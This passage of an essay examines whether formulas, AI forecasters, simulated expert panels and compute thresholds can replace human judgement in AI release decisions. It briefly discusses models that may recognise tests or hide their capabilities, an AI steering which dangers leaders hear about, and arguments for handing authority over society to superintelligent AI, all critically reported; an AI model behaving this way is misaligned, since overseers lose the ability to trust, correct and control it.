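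Robyn Dawes found in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas can beat human judges without weights carefully fitted to past cases, because the exact weights hardly matter. In one of his data sets, students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from a list of facts about each. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that weighted every fact equally reached 0.60. Formulas with random weights averaged 0.51, as long as each weight pointed in the right direction. A formula built to imitate the students' own predictions also did better than the students, at 0.50.

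The copy does better because people apply their own rules inconsistently. Suppose the rule a judge follows on average correlates 0.5 with the outcome, but half the variance in her answers comes from tiredness, mood and the order of the files. Her actual answers then correlate only 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35. A formula that applied her rule the same way every time would correlate 0.5 with the outcome, using only the information she already has.

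Dawes thought experts were good at choosing the variables for a prediction, such as exam results for predicting later grades, but bad at combining them. For AI risk, choosing the variables is the harder part. A model that refuses more dangerous requests in testing may be safer, or it may have learned to recognise a test, and someone who can't tell which can't decide whether a higher refusal rate should raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

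### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to formulas. A formula might predict, from a professor's age and habits, that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. The formula has no variable for broken legs, because they are too rare to have affected the data.

This shows that overriding a formula is sometimes right, but not that people who are free to override one do better. Suppose a formula answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. An expert who reverses some of its answers improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks, although it is wrong in only a fifth of all cases. An expert who knows about a broken leg can easily meet that standard, but one who has only a vague feeling that a case is different probably can't.

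The evidence suggests that people override formulas too often. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians saw the formula's answer and could override it, and concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that the clinicians' bad corrections outnumbered their good ones. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found something similar in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a study of companies that used a job test to recruit low-skilled service workers. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner.

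Clinicians and recruiters handle many similar cases, which provide plenty of data for building a formula. A company releases a frontier model only a few times a year, and the next one may differ from all the others. Decisive facts that no formula includes, such as a theft of the model's code the night before release, are probably more common in release decisions. Nobody has measured how much more common they are, or whether managers would distinguish them from false alarms any better than clinicians do.

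### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who often judge a situation correctly at a glance. They set out to map their disagreement but found little, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while people who forecast politics years ahead meet neither. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right, since people can feel sure of themselves without having learned anything.

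Some people in AI governance work under these conditions. An engineer who attacks a company's misuse classifiers all day learns within minutes whether each attempt got through, so her sense of their weaknesses deserves attention, at least until a new model changes the pattern. A policy analyst who predicts whether a bill will pass by June learns by then whether she was right, though she may see only a few such bills a year.

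Someone estimating how much a model would help a terrorist build a weapon is much worse off. If no attack happens, she learns almost nothing, and if one does, investigators may never find out which software the attacker used. The environment is also irregular. Jackson and colleagues observe that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance how their systems might fail, whereas general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings where nobody can list the possible failures.

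Formulas need much the same conditions. Dawes's equal weights don't have to be fitted to data, but somebody still needs past outcomes to check that they work. All of Grove's 136 studies concerned outcomes that researchers could observe, so they show that formulas beat experts where there are answers to learn from, but not whether formulas do better where there are none.

### AI systems as forecasters

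Meehl's formulas were narrow, so someone had to build one for parole and another for grades. An AI forecaster takes almost any question in ordinary language, searches the news and gives a probability. If such systems match the best human forecasters, the case for replacing human judgement no longer depends on having a formula for each question.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, defines it as the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the score penalizes overconfidence. Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

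Early claims that AI had caught up with superforecasters relied on tests using past events, which are fast but unreliable. The system's training data may include the outcome, or a search may return an article written after the event. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review from the forecasting platform Metaculus, does not treat such claims as settled, including one based on a score of 0.108 for the AIA system against 0.111 for superforecasters.

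The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks only about events that have not happened yet. Its "dataset" questions come automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and its "market" questions come from prediction platforms. In October 2025, the best language model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, which often concern one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

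"Indistinguishable" means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute compares people and machines on different questions and adjusts for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that they had worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally make them accurate.

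Its other objection, which matters more for governance, is that the AI systems may see the current market price on market questions. The forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the August leaderboard, which listed 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 had done worse than the price they were given. After a correction for the number of tests, none had beaten it, including the superforecasters' median. A tool that repeats the market price may be useful to an official, but it depends on what many traders believe, and there is no market on whether a particular company's safeguards will hold.

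Metaculus compares people and machines on the same fresh questions each season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, answered 99 questions in early 2026 against a team made up of the ten best bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's comments. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. If an event happens, the bot team scores

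100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

so a bot team that said 60% when the professionals said 66% would score about −9.5. A score of zero means equal accuracy.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20.0. On yes-or-no questions, that is like giving the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the professionals did. The average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap could easily be luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Averaging also has limits, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. It cancels random errors, but adding many weak forecasters brings in errors they share.

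Results from the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, support the same conclusion. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reported that humans took the top two places in the spring cup and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. In the same piece, de Neufville withdrew his verdict of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but anyone can check the standings on the public leaderboard.

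The best tools and the best human forecasters are about equally accurate on short-run questions. That favours the tools, because a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can answer a thousand questions overnight. Most officials don't have access to superforecasters, so the fair comparison for them is between the tools and their own staff.

### Forecasting what a decision would change

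Someone deciding on a release needs to know what would happen under each option, and AI forecasters have a weaker record on this than on predicting what will happen. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in about 2025 in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters in November 2026.

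A correct conditional forecast can still mislead an official about a policy's effect. Suppose she asks whether delaying the release of AI models reduces cyberattacks. Companies tend to delay the models that worry them most, so more attacks may follow delayed models than others even if every delay prevents some attacks. A forecaster who has noticed this pattern will rightly say that attacks are more likely given a delay. If the official takes that as the effect of delaying, she will conclude that she should allow the next model to be released without a delay.

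An AI system could try to separate cause from correlation by making hundreds of conditional forecasts that hold fixed other factors, such as how dangerous the model is. Making that many would exhaust a human team. Checking the answer is harder, because nobody can rerun the year without the delay. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Success there would be encouraging, but real attackers aren't bound by fixed rules as the game's players are.

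### How well people predicted AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for threats to humanity and for nearer events, and tried without much success to persuade one another. By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the forecasts. The participants had given low probabilities to the AI progress that occurred:

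| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a probability of 9% do sometimes happen, so one such result would not show much. Four in the same direction look like a shared mistake, though perhaps only one, since faster progress in language models than expected would account for all four. The participants also expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

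Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two very crude formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This repeats Meehl's result, although the questions favoured the formulas because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, as expected if much of the individual error was noise. The median may have beaten the no-change formula, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

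A few years later, people who follow AI closely predicted test scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom had worked on or studied AI and expected it to advance fast. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and AI's best result was 40.7%. They were also close on three other tests, but expected 62% on the hacking test Cybench, where AI reached 82%.

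The forecasters were less successful at predicting AI's consequences. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help create chemical, biological or similar weapons from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. They also expected the public to be far more concerned about AI than it was. Regulators care about test scores mainly for what they imply about money, weapons and public life, and the forecasters had less data on those.

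The institute's newer expert panel has had similar trouble. In spring 2026 the institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The actual figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed three weeks later.

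In an earlier forecast, the panel gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). These are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which people had solved one. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven. The forecast was technically right, because it called the event likely, but anyone who had planned around it would have expected to wait years.

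AI forecasters have made the same error. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Replacing human forecasters with AI would therefore leave the bias in place. Extending a trend line would reduce the bias for many test scores, but it can't predict when a rising score will start to matter outside the test.

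### Language models in the role of experts

When risk modellers lack data on outcomes, they ask experts, but few experts have the time. SaferAI therefore used language models in place of experts in most of its cyberattack scenarios. Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz examined this kind of substitution in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and then estimate again. Lorenz and Fritz simulated such panels with language models and had them estimate quantities from three cybersecurity benchmarks whose true values were known. The estimates correlated 0.87 to 0.95 with the true values. For risk estimates, where the truth is unknown, they compared the simulated panels with human ones. In one comparison, the simulated panel's estimates were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' estimates were to each other.

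This is good evidence that a language model can give a modeller roughly the same estimate as an expert panel, in minutes instead of months, but much weaker evidence that the estimate is right. Language models learn from what experts write, so they can reproduce experts' mistakes along with their knowledge. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks. A simulated panel that agreed with them perfectly would have been just as wrong. It is also unclear which experts a model should match, since Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts.

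A simulated panel can also look more certain than it should. If n estimates have equal variance and each pair correlates at ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Ten human experts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.7 independent experts. Ten characters played by one language model might correlate at 0.8, which is equivalent to about 1.2. Their close agreement would then come mostly from sharing a model.

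Using AI to estimate the risks of AI adds a circularity. A language model's training data end at some date, so they contain least about the newest systems, which are the ones being assessed. The model may also share a fault with the system it is assessing. If a developer's training methods produce models that hide what they can do, a risk estimate from one of those models is poor evidence that the others don't. The developer also has a commercial interest in the estimate. Using a competitor's model reduces this conflict of interest but helps less with the other two problems, because companies train on similar data with similar methods. Human experts also have interests and blind spots, but these are less likely to have the same source as the risks they are estimating.

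### Rare catastrophes and checkable proofs

When events are rare, even years of outcomes give little evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 5%, and a decade passes without one. The first forecaster's estimate implied a 90% chance of such a decade (0.99¹⁰), and the second's implied 60% (0.95¹⁰). Someone who began by trusting them equally should now favour the first by three to two, which is too weak a basis for policy. A catastrophe would favour the second by five to one, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

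In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their views on the risk of human extinction, so their records on ordinary questions did not help to fill the gap. A weak link may still exist, because accuracy was measured on only 38 questions and the resulting noise pushes correlations towards zero. Good average performance can also hide errors where they matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

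AI now reasons so well that one might still trust it on these questions. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic, because a sceptic could run the checker. People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the conjecture, but that is far less work than following the proof.

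Suppose the same AI system puts the chance of a major attack within a year of a model's release at 12%. Mathematicians accepted the proof because it had been checked, but no program can check this forecast. If the company releases the model and nothing happens, 12% and 2% both remain believable. If it holds the model back, nobody learns whether an attack would have followed its release. The system's mathematical ability is still a reason to read its argument carefully, since someone who reasons well in one field often does in another.

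The case against replacing human judgement with tools rests partly on the premise that tools can reliably do only some of the tasks in a decision. For estimation, that premise is false on questions that come up often and resolve within months, because tools already match the best people on them. An agency that keeps a committee for such questions needs a reason other than accuracy. The premise holds for rare catastrophes, but experts can't make reliable estimates about those either. An official may still prefer the expert for the sake of accountability.

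## Weighing values and answering for the decision

Suppose every expert and every AI forecaster agrees that releasing a new model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company can't use that probability alone to decide whether to release the model, because the decision also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the loss from keeping a safe model off the market.

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and B the benefit lost by withholding a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected loss of p × H, and withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. Withholding is therefore better when

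p × H > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H)

If H is 99 times B, the threshold is 1%, so a model with an estimate of 0.5% can be released. If H is 999 times B, the threshold is 0.1%, and the same model can't be released. More testing can't resolve a dispute between people who hold these two views, because they already agree about the model.

At 0.5%, the two options are equally good when H is 199 times B, so people only need to decide whether the ratio of H to B is above or below 199, not state it exactly. A better estimate can also end the dispute if it is far from everyone's threshold. At 20%, for example, everyone who thinks H is more than four times B should withhold the model.

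The rule adds up gains and losses as if they all went to one person. But much of B goes to the company and its customers, while H falls partly on people who never used the model. Someone might accept a 0.5% risk to herself for a large gain and still think it wrong to impose that risk on strangers. The rule doesn't account for this difference, so whoever sets the limit on acceptable risk has to decide how to treat it.

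### Values inside the estimate

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the work cannot be divided as the rule suggests, with tools supplying p and people supplying the ratio of H to B. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the possibility of such mistakes inductive risk.

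Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report probabilities and leave decisions to others, without accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. He thought they had to work this way, because a batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of proof suits both uses. An AI forecaster comes close to his ideal scientist because it outputs probabilities, and the Brier score rewards their accuracy regardless of how they will be used.

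Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that anyone who reports a probability of 0.5% has accepted the claim that the evidence supports that figure. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Even if that answer works, values can enter earlier, while people are producing the evidence.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) used research on whether dioxins cause cancer to show how value judgements can enter data. Three groups of pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers, years apart, and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist has to classify even a borderline slide. Being too quick to see tumours may lead to needless regulation, while being too slow may leave people exposed to a poison. Her choice is already in the data when somebody else calculates a probability from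 them.

Risk modellers face similar choices. Suppose a modeller wants to know how often AI contributes to ransomware attacks and has 100 incident reports. AI clearly played a part in 10 of them, and 20 are unclear. Counting only the clear cases gives 10%, and including the unclear ones gives 30%. Jeffrey would tell her to give each unclear case a probability, and if she gives each one 50%, her estimate is 20%. She should do that, but she also has to decide how long to investigate each case, which reports are too unreliable to include, and which kinds of attack to leave out. SaferAI's modellers, for example, measured harm only in dollars and in effect gave unforeseen routes of attack a probability of zero. Putting a probability on every such choice would take another model, and building that model would involve more choices of the same kind.

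Jeffrey's advice therefore removes many value choices from a risk model but not all of them. Whether the remaining choices matter depends on the decision. Suppose every defensible set of modelling choices gives a probability between 0.2% and 0.8%. At any probability in that range, someone who thinks H is 99 times B should release the AI model, and someone who thinks H is 999 times B should withhold it. The modeller's choices can change the decision only for people whose ratio of H to B lies between about 124 and 499.

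### Prediction and judgement in economics

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb formalised this division in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018). Their decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which has the same payoff in every state of the world, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on the state. Prediction gives her information about which state she is in. They use "judgment" in a narrower sense than the one used here, to mean the effort of working out what the payoff would be in each state. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper.

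In their model, prediction and judgement are complements (more of one makes the other more valuable) as long as judgement is not too difficult. The release rule illustrates this when B is 1 and p is 0.5%. If H is 99, the company's best choice without further information is to release, with an expected loss of 0.495. A perfect test for danger would remove that loss, so it is worth 0.495. If H is 999, the best choice is to withhold, with an expected loss of 0.995, and the same test is worth about twice as much. A company that has never thought about H doesn't know how much to spend on the test, and may not know what to do with the result if the test is imperfect.

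This gives some support to people who expect AI to make human judgement more important, but the economists qualified it. When there are very many possible states, nobody can work out all the payoffs, and the effect of better prediction then depends heavily on whether it makes automating the decision possible. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also showed that people will sometimes delegate a decision to a machine even when human input would improve it, because the improvement may not justify the human attention required. The economists' definition of judgement does not require a human to do the judging. If people's valuations follow a pattern, an AI system could learn to predict them too.

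### Could AI learn what people value?

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to testing this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through fair discussion. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one statement. The members then criticised it, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

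The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. In one, with 439 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of a participant acting as mediator 56% of the time. This is a modest preference, and the human mediators were not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points over the process. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to represent the British population. The system could also produce a statement almost immediately for any number of groups, which no team of human mediators could do.

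A month later, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model to predict individuals' survey answers. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the model the transcripts. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched about 69% of people's answers. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model was 85% as accurate as the people themselves. A minister who wants to know how voters feel about a risk could learn a lot from such a system, probably more than from the few constituents who write to her.

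Even perfect knowledge of everyone's values would not settle how to combine them. Suppose a third of the public thinks the harm from a dangerous release is 50 times the benefit of a safe one, another third thinks it is 150 times, and the rest think it is 1,000 times. If the chance that a release is dangerous is 0.5%, it would be justified using the median ratio of 150 but not the mean of 400. The machine could predict which method people would prefer, but they may disagree about that as well.

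People's values can also change while they discuss them. Opinions in the Habermas Machine groups moved closer together during the process, so a system that used only people's first answers would have reported a more divided public. A better system might predict where the discussion would end, making the discussion itself unnecessary.

Predicting what people would choose is different from having the authority to choose for them. Even if a pollster could forecast every election to within a tenth of a point, few people would want to cancel the elections. A vote, unlike a forecast, gives the winner a right to govern, and it lets voters depart from the prediction. In Tessler's experiments, the system predicted how participants would rank its drafts, but they could still criticise and reject its statement. An agency that used the predictions to set a policy without asking anyone would be using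 much the same technology for a very different purpose.

### Who answers for the decision

The case for keeping a person in charge therefore rests partly on accountability. Its premises are:

1. When a decision exposes others to serious harm, somebody must be able to explain it and face consequences if it was careless.
2. A computational tool cannot face consequences, because fines, dismissal and prison are not sanctions on software.
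3. If a tool's output settles the decision, no person made it, so nobody can properly answer for it.
4. Therefore a tool's output should not settle such a decision.

The third premise is the weakest. A board that lets a test score decide on a release has chosen the test and can answer for that choice, and a court can make the company pay for the damage. That kind of accountability may be enough for frequent, small decisions. A police force can defend a speed camera by showing that it is accurate, without explaining each ticket as a separate judgement. Frontier releases are different because there are so few of them. If one release out of five harms people, it is a poor answer to tell them that the procedure is usually reliable, especially if nobody considered whether it suited that model.

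Keeping a human official doesn't guarantee accountability either. If she lacks the time or power to disagree with the tool, the public can only blame her for a decision she didn't make. Laws that require human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, can have this result if badly applied.

Legitimacy concerns the right to decide, which a person can lack even if she will answer for the results. An argument from legitimacy might run as follows:

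1. People who must live with a serious public risk are entitled to some control over who decides about it.
2. That control includes the power to replace whoever decides.
3. Being more accurate does not by itself give anyone the right to decide for others.
4. Therefore a tool's accuracy does not entitle it to settle the decision.

This leaves room for delegation. Legislatures already let central banks set interest rates, partly because they expect better results, and they can take the power back. In principle, a legislature could authorise an AI system in the same way. But Calo and the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron have argued that lawmakers delegate power to agencies because of their expertise and discretion, so an agency that hands its decisions to software removes the reason it was given the power. On this view, the agency would need new permission from the legislature, however good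 the software was.

The strongest objection to both arguments is that outcomes matter more than procedures. If an AI system's decisions would prevent a thousand deaths that a committee's would not, it seems callous to tell the victims' families that the committee was accountable. Accountability is also valuable largely because it makes people careful, and a system that was already more careful than any official might need less of it. The objection has no quick answer, and a sensible defender of human decisions should admit that they sometimes lead to worse outcomes.

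The objection is most convincing where outcomes can be measured and people agree on which are better. Safety agencies can count crashes per mile for human drivers and for self-driving cars, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. But after a decision to release a frontier model, nobody can observe what the other choice would have led to, and people disagree about how to weigh the losses. "Better outcomes" then means better according to somebody's values, which again raises the question of who may choose those values.

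Power can also become hard to take back. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. They expect voting and consumer choice to lose force as AI replaces human work and thinking, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Organisations that keep people involved would lose out to those that don't. This argument about a possible future has not been tested directly, but it gives a reason to care about many small delegations, even if each looks harmless and a legislature could formally reverse it.

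### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies' leaders argued about these questions in public in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people, refusing to give it control is irrational or even unethical. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars. Mills also quoted Amodei's remark from February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", though Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse.

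Rival executives defended human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said neither efficiency nor security is worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished AI that governs people from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the first "a terrible idea" and his view of the second "mixed". Altman had used the same two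 words about a gradual handover.

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

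The executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel makes them seem. The hard cases are tasks that also involve some governing. An AI system that runs a company's safety research from start to finish is completing a task, but it also determines which dangers the company's leaders hear about. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem when he said AI may need limits on how autonomously it builds the next generation of AI.

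Others openly defend a handover. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with human values. He suggests simply asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that it was aligned, and asks where most of humanity would have consented. Her question about consent would remain even if the technical problem were solved, because Alexander's phrase "satisfied ourselves" does not specify who "we" are.

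Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect a handover of control to AI without wanting one. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said in a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that opponents of a handover have no workable plan for avoiding it, and that not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative he knows of that is no worse. This is a serious practical challenge to them, but the difficulty of preventing a handover wouldn't give the AI a right to rule.

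### Who can challenge a model

Citizens can also lose influence while humans remain formally in charge. If officials debate AI policy through networks of conditional probabilities, citizens who can't read the networks may have no way to take part, and influence will pass to those who can read them.

Defenders of formal models reply that a written model exposes its assumptions to outsiders as well as experts. Software could help by linking each number to the sentence it came from and letting readers explore a diagram without the mathematics.

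The release rule suggests that both sides have a point. A nurse with no training in statistics may be unable to dispute an estimate of 0.5%, but she can dispute the claim that a catastrophe would be only 99 times as bad as a delay. She knows what to object to if the company publishes that ratio, but not if it publishes only the words "acceptable risk". She is less likely to notice what the model leaves out, such as deaths when it counts only dollars, unless somebody tells her in plain language.

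Seeing an assumption also doesn't give her the power to change it. She has that power only if the company or regulator invites objections before it decides, gives people time and expert help to prepare them, and explains why it accepted or rejected each one. An agency could do this with or without a formal model, but a model makes it easier to check whether an objection changed anything, because anyone can compare the numbers before and after.

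## Metrics and thresholds that trigger decisions automatically

When people set a threshold, they decide in advance what action a measurement will trigger. Thresholds come closer than any other tool in use to replacing human judgement, though how close depends on who can override the result.

### The European count of training operations

Engineers can count or estimate the arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

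The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notice, it can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. It can also designate a model that used less computation, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission's criteria include the model's size, training data and test results, and how many businesses use it.

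A numerical threshold starts this process, but officials can depart from it in either direction, so the tool supports their judgement. The threshold mainly determines who has to make the case. The Commission has to give reasons for treating a model below the threshold as risky, while the company has to show that a model above it is safe enough to be exempt. When there is too little evidence for either side to prove anything, which is common with new models, the classification in practice depends on whether the model is above or below the threshold.

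*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using training compute as an initial filter. The paper calls compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but companies can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins, when nobody can test the model yet.

A compute threshold works as long as the most dangerous models also take the most compute to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, these included models that advanced the frontier. California's act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If McCandlish counts operations as the act does, some of the most capable models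 in the world fall outside that definition. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably catches more of them, and the Commission can designate the rest.

Better methods will widen the gap. If they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would not cover the newer model.

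Companies can also make a model more capable after training by giving it longer to reason about each question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier AI laws mostly assume that capability comes from scale in the first stage of training, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. The European count includes both the first stage and later training before release, but not the computation a model uses to answer. A model that fails to break into a system after a minute of reasoning but succeeds after a day therefore has the same count in both cases.

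### Deriving capability limits from risk limits

A regulator could set a limit on harm directly. Under American aviation rules, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold and think it is the ideal basis for a decision in theory. In practice, estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to support such decisions.

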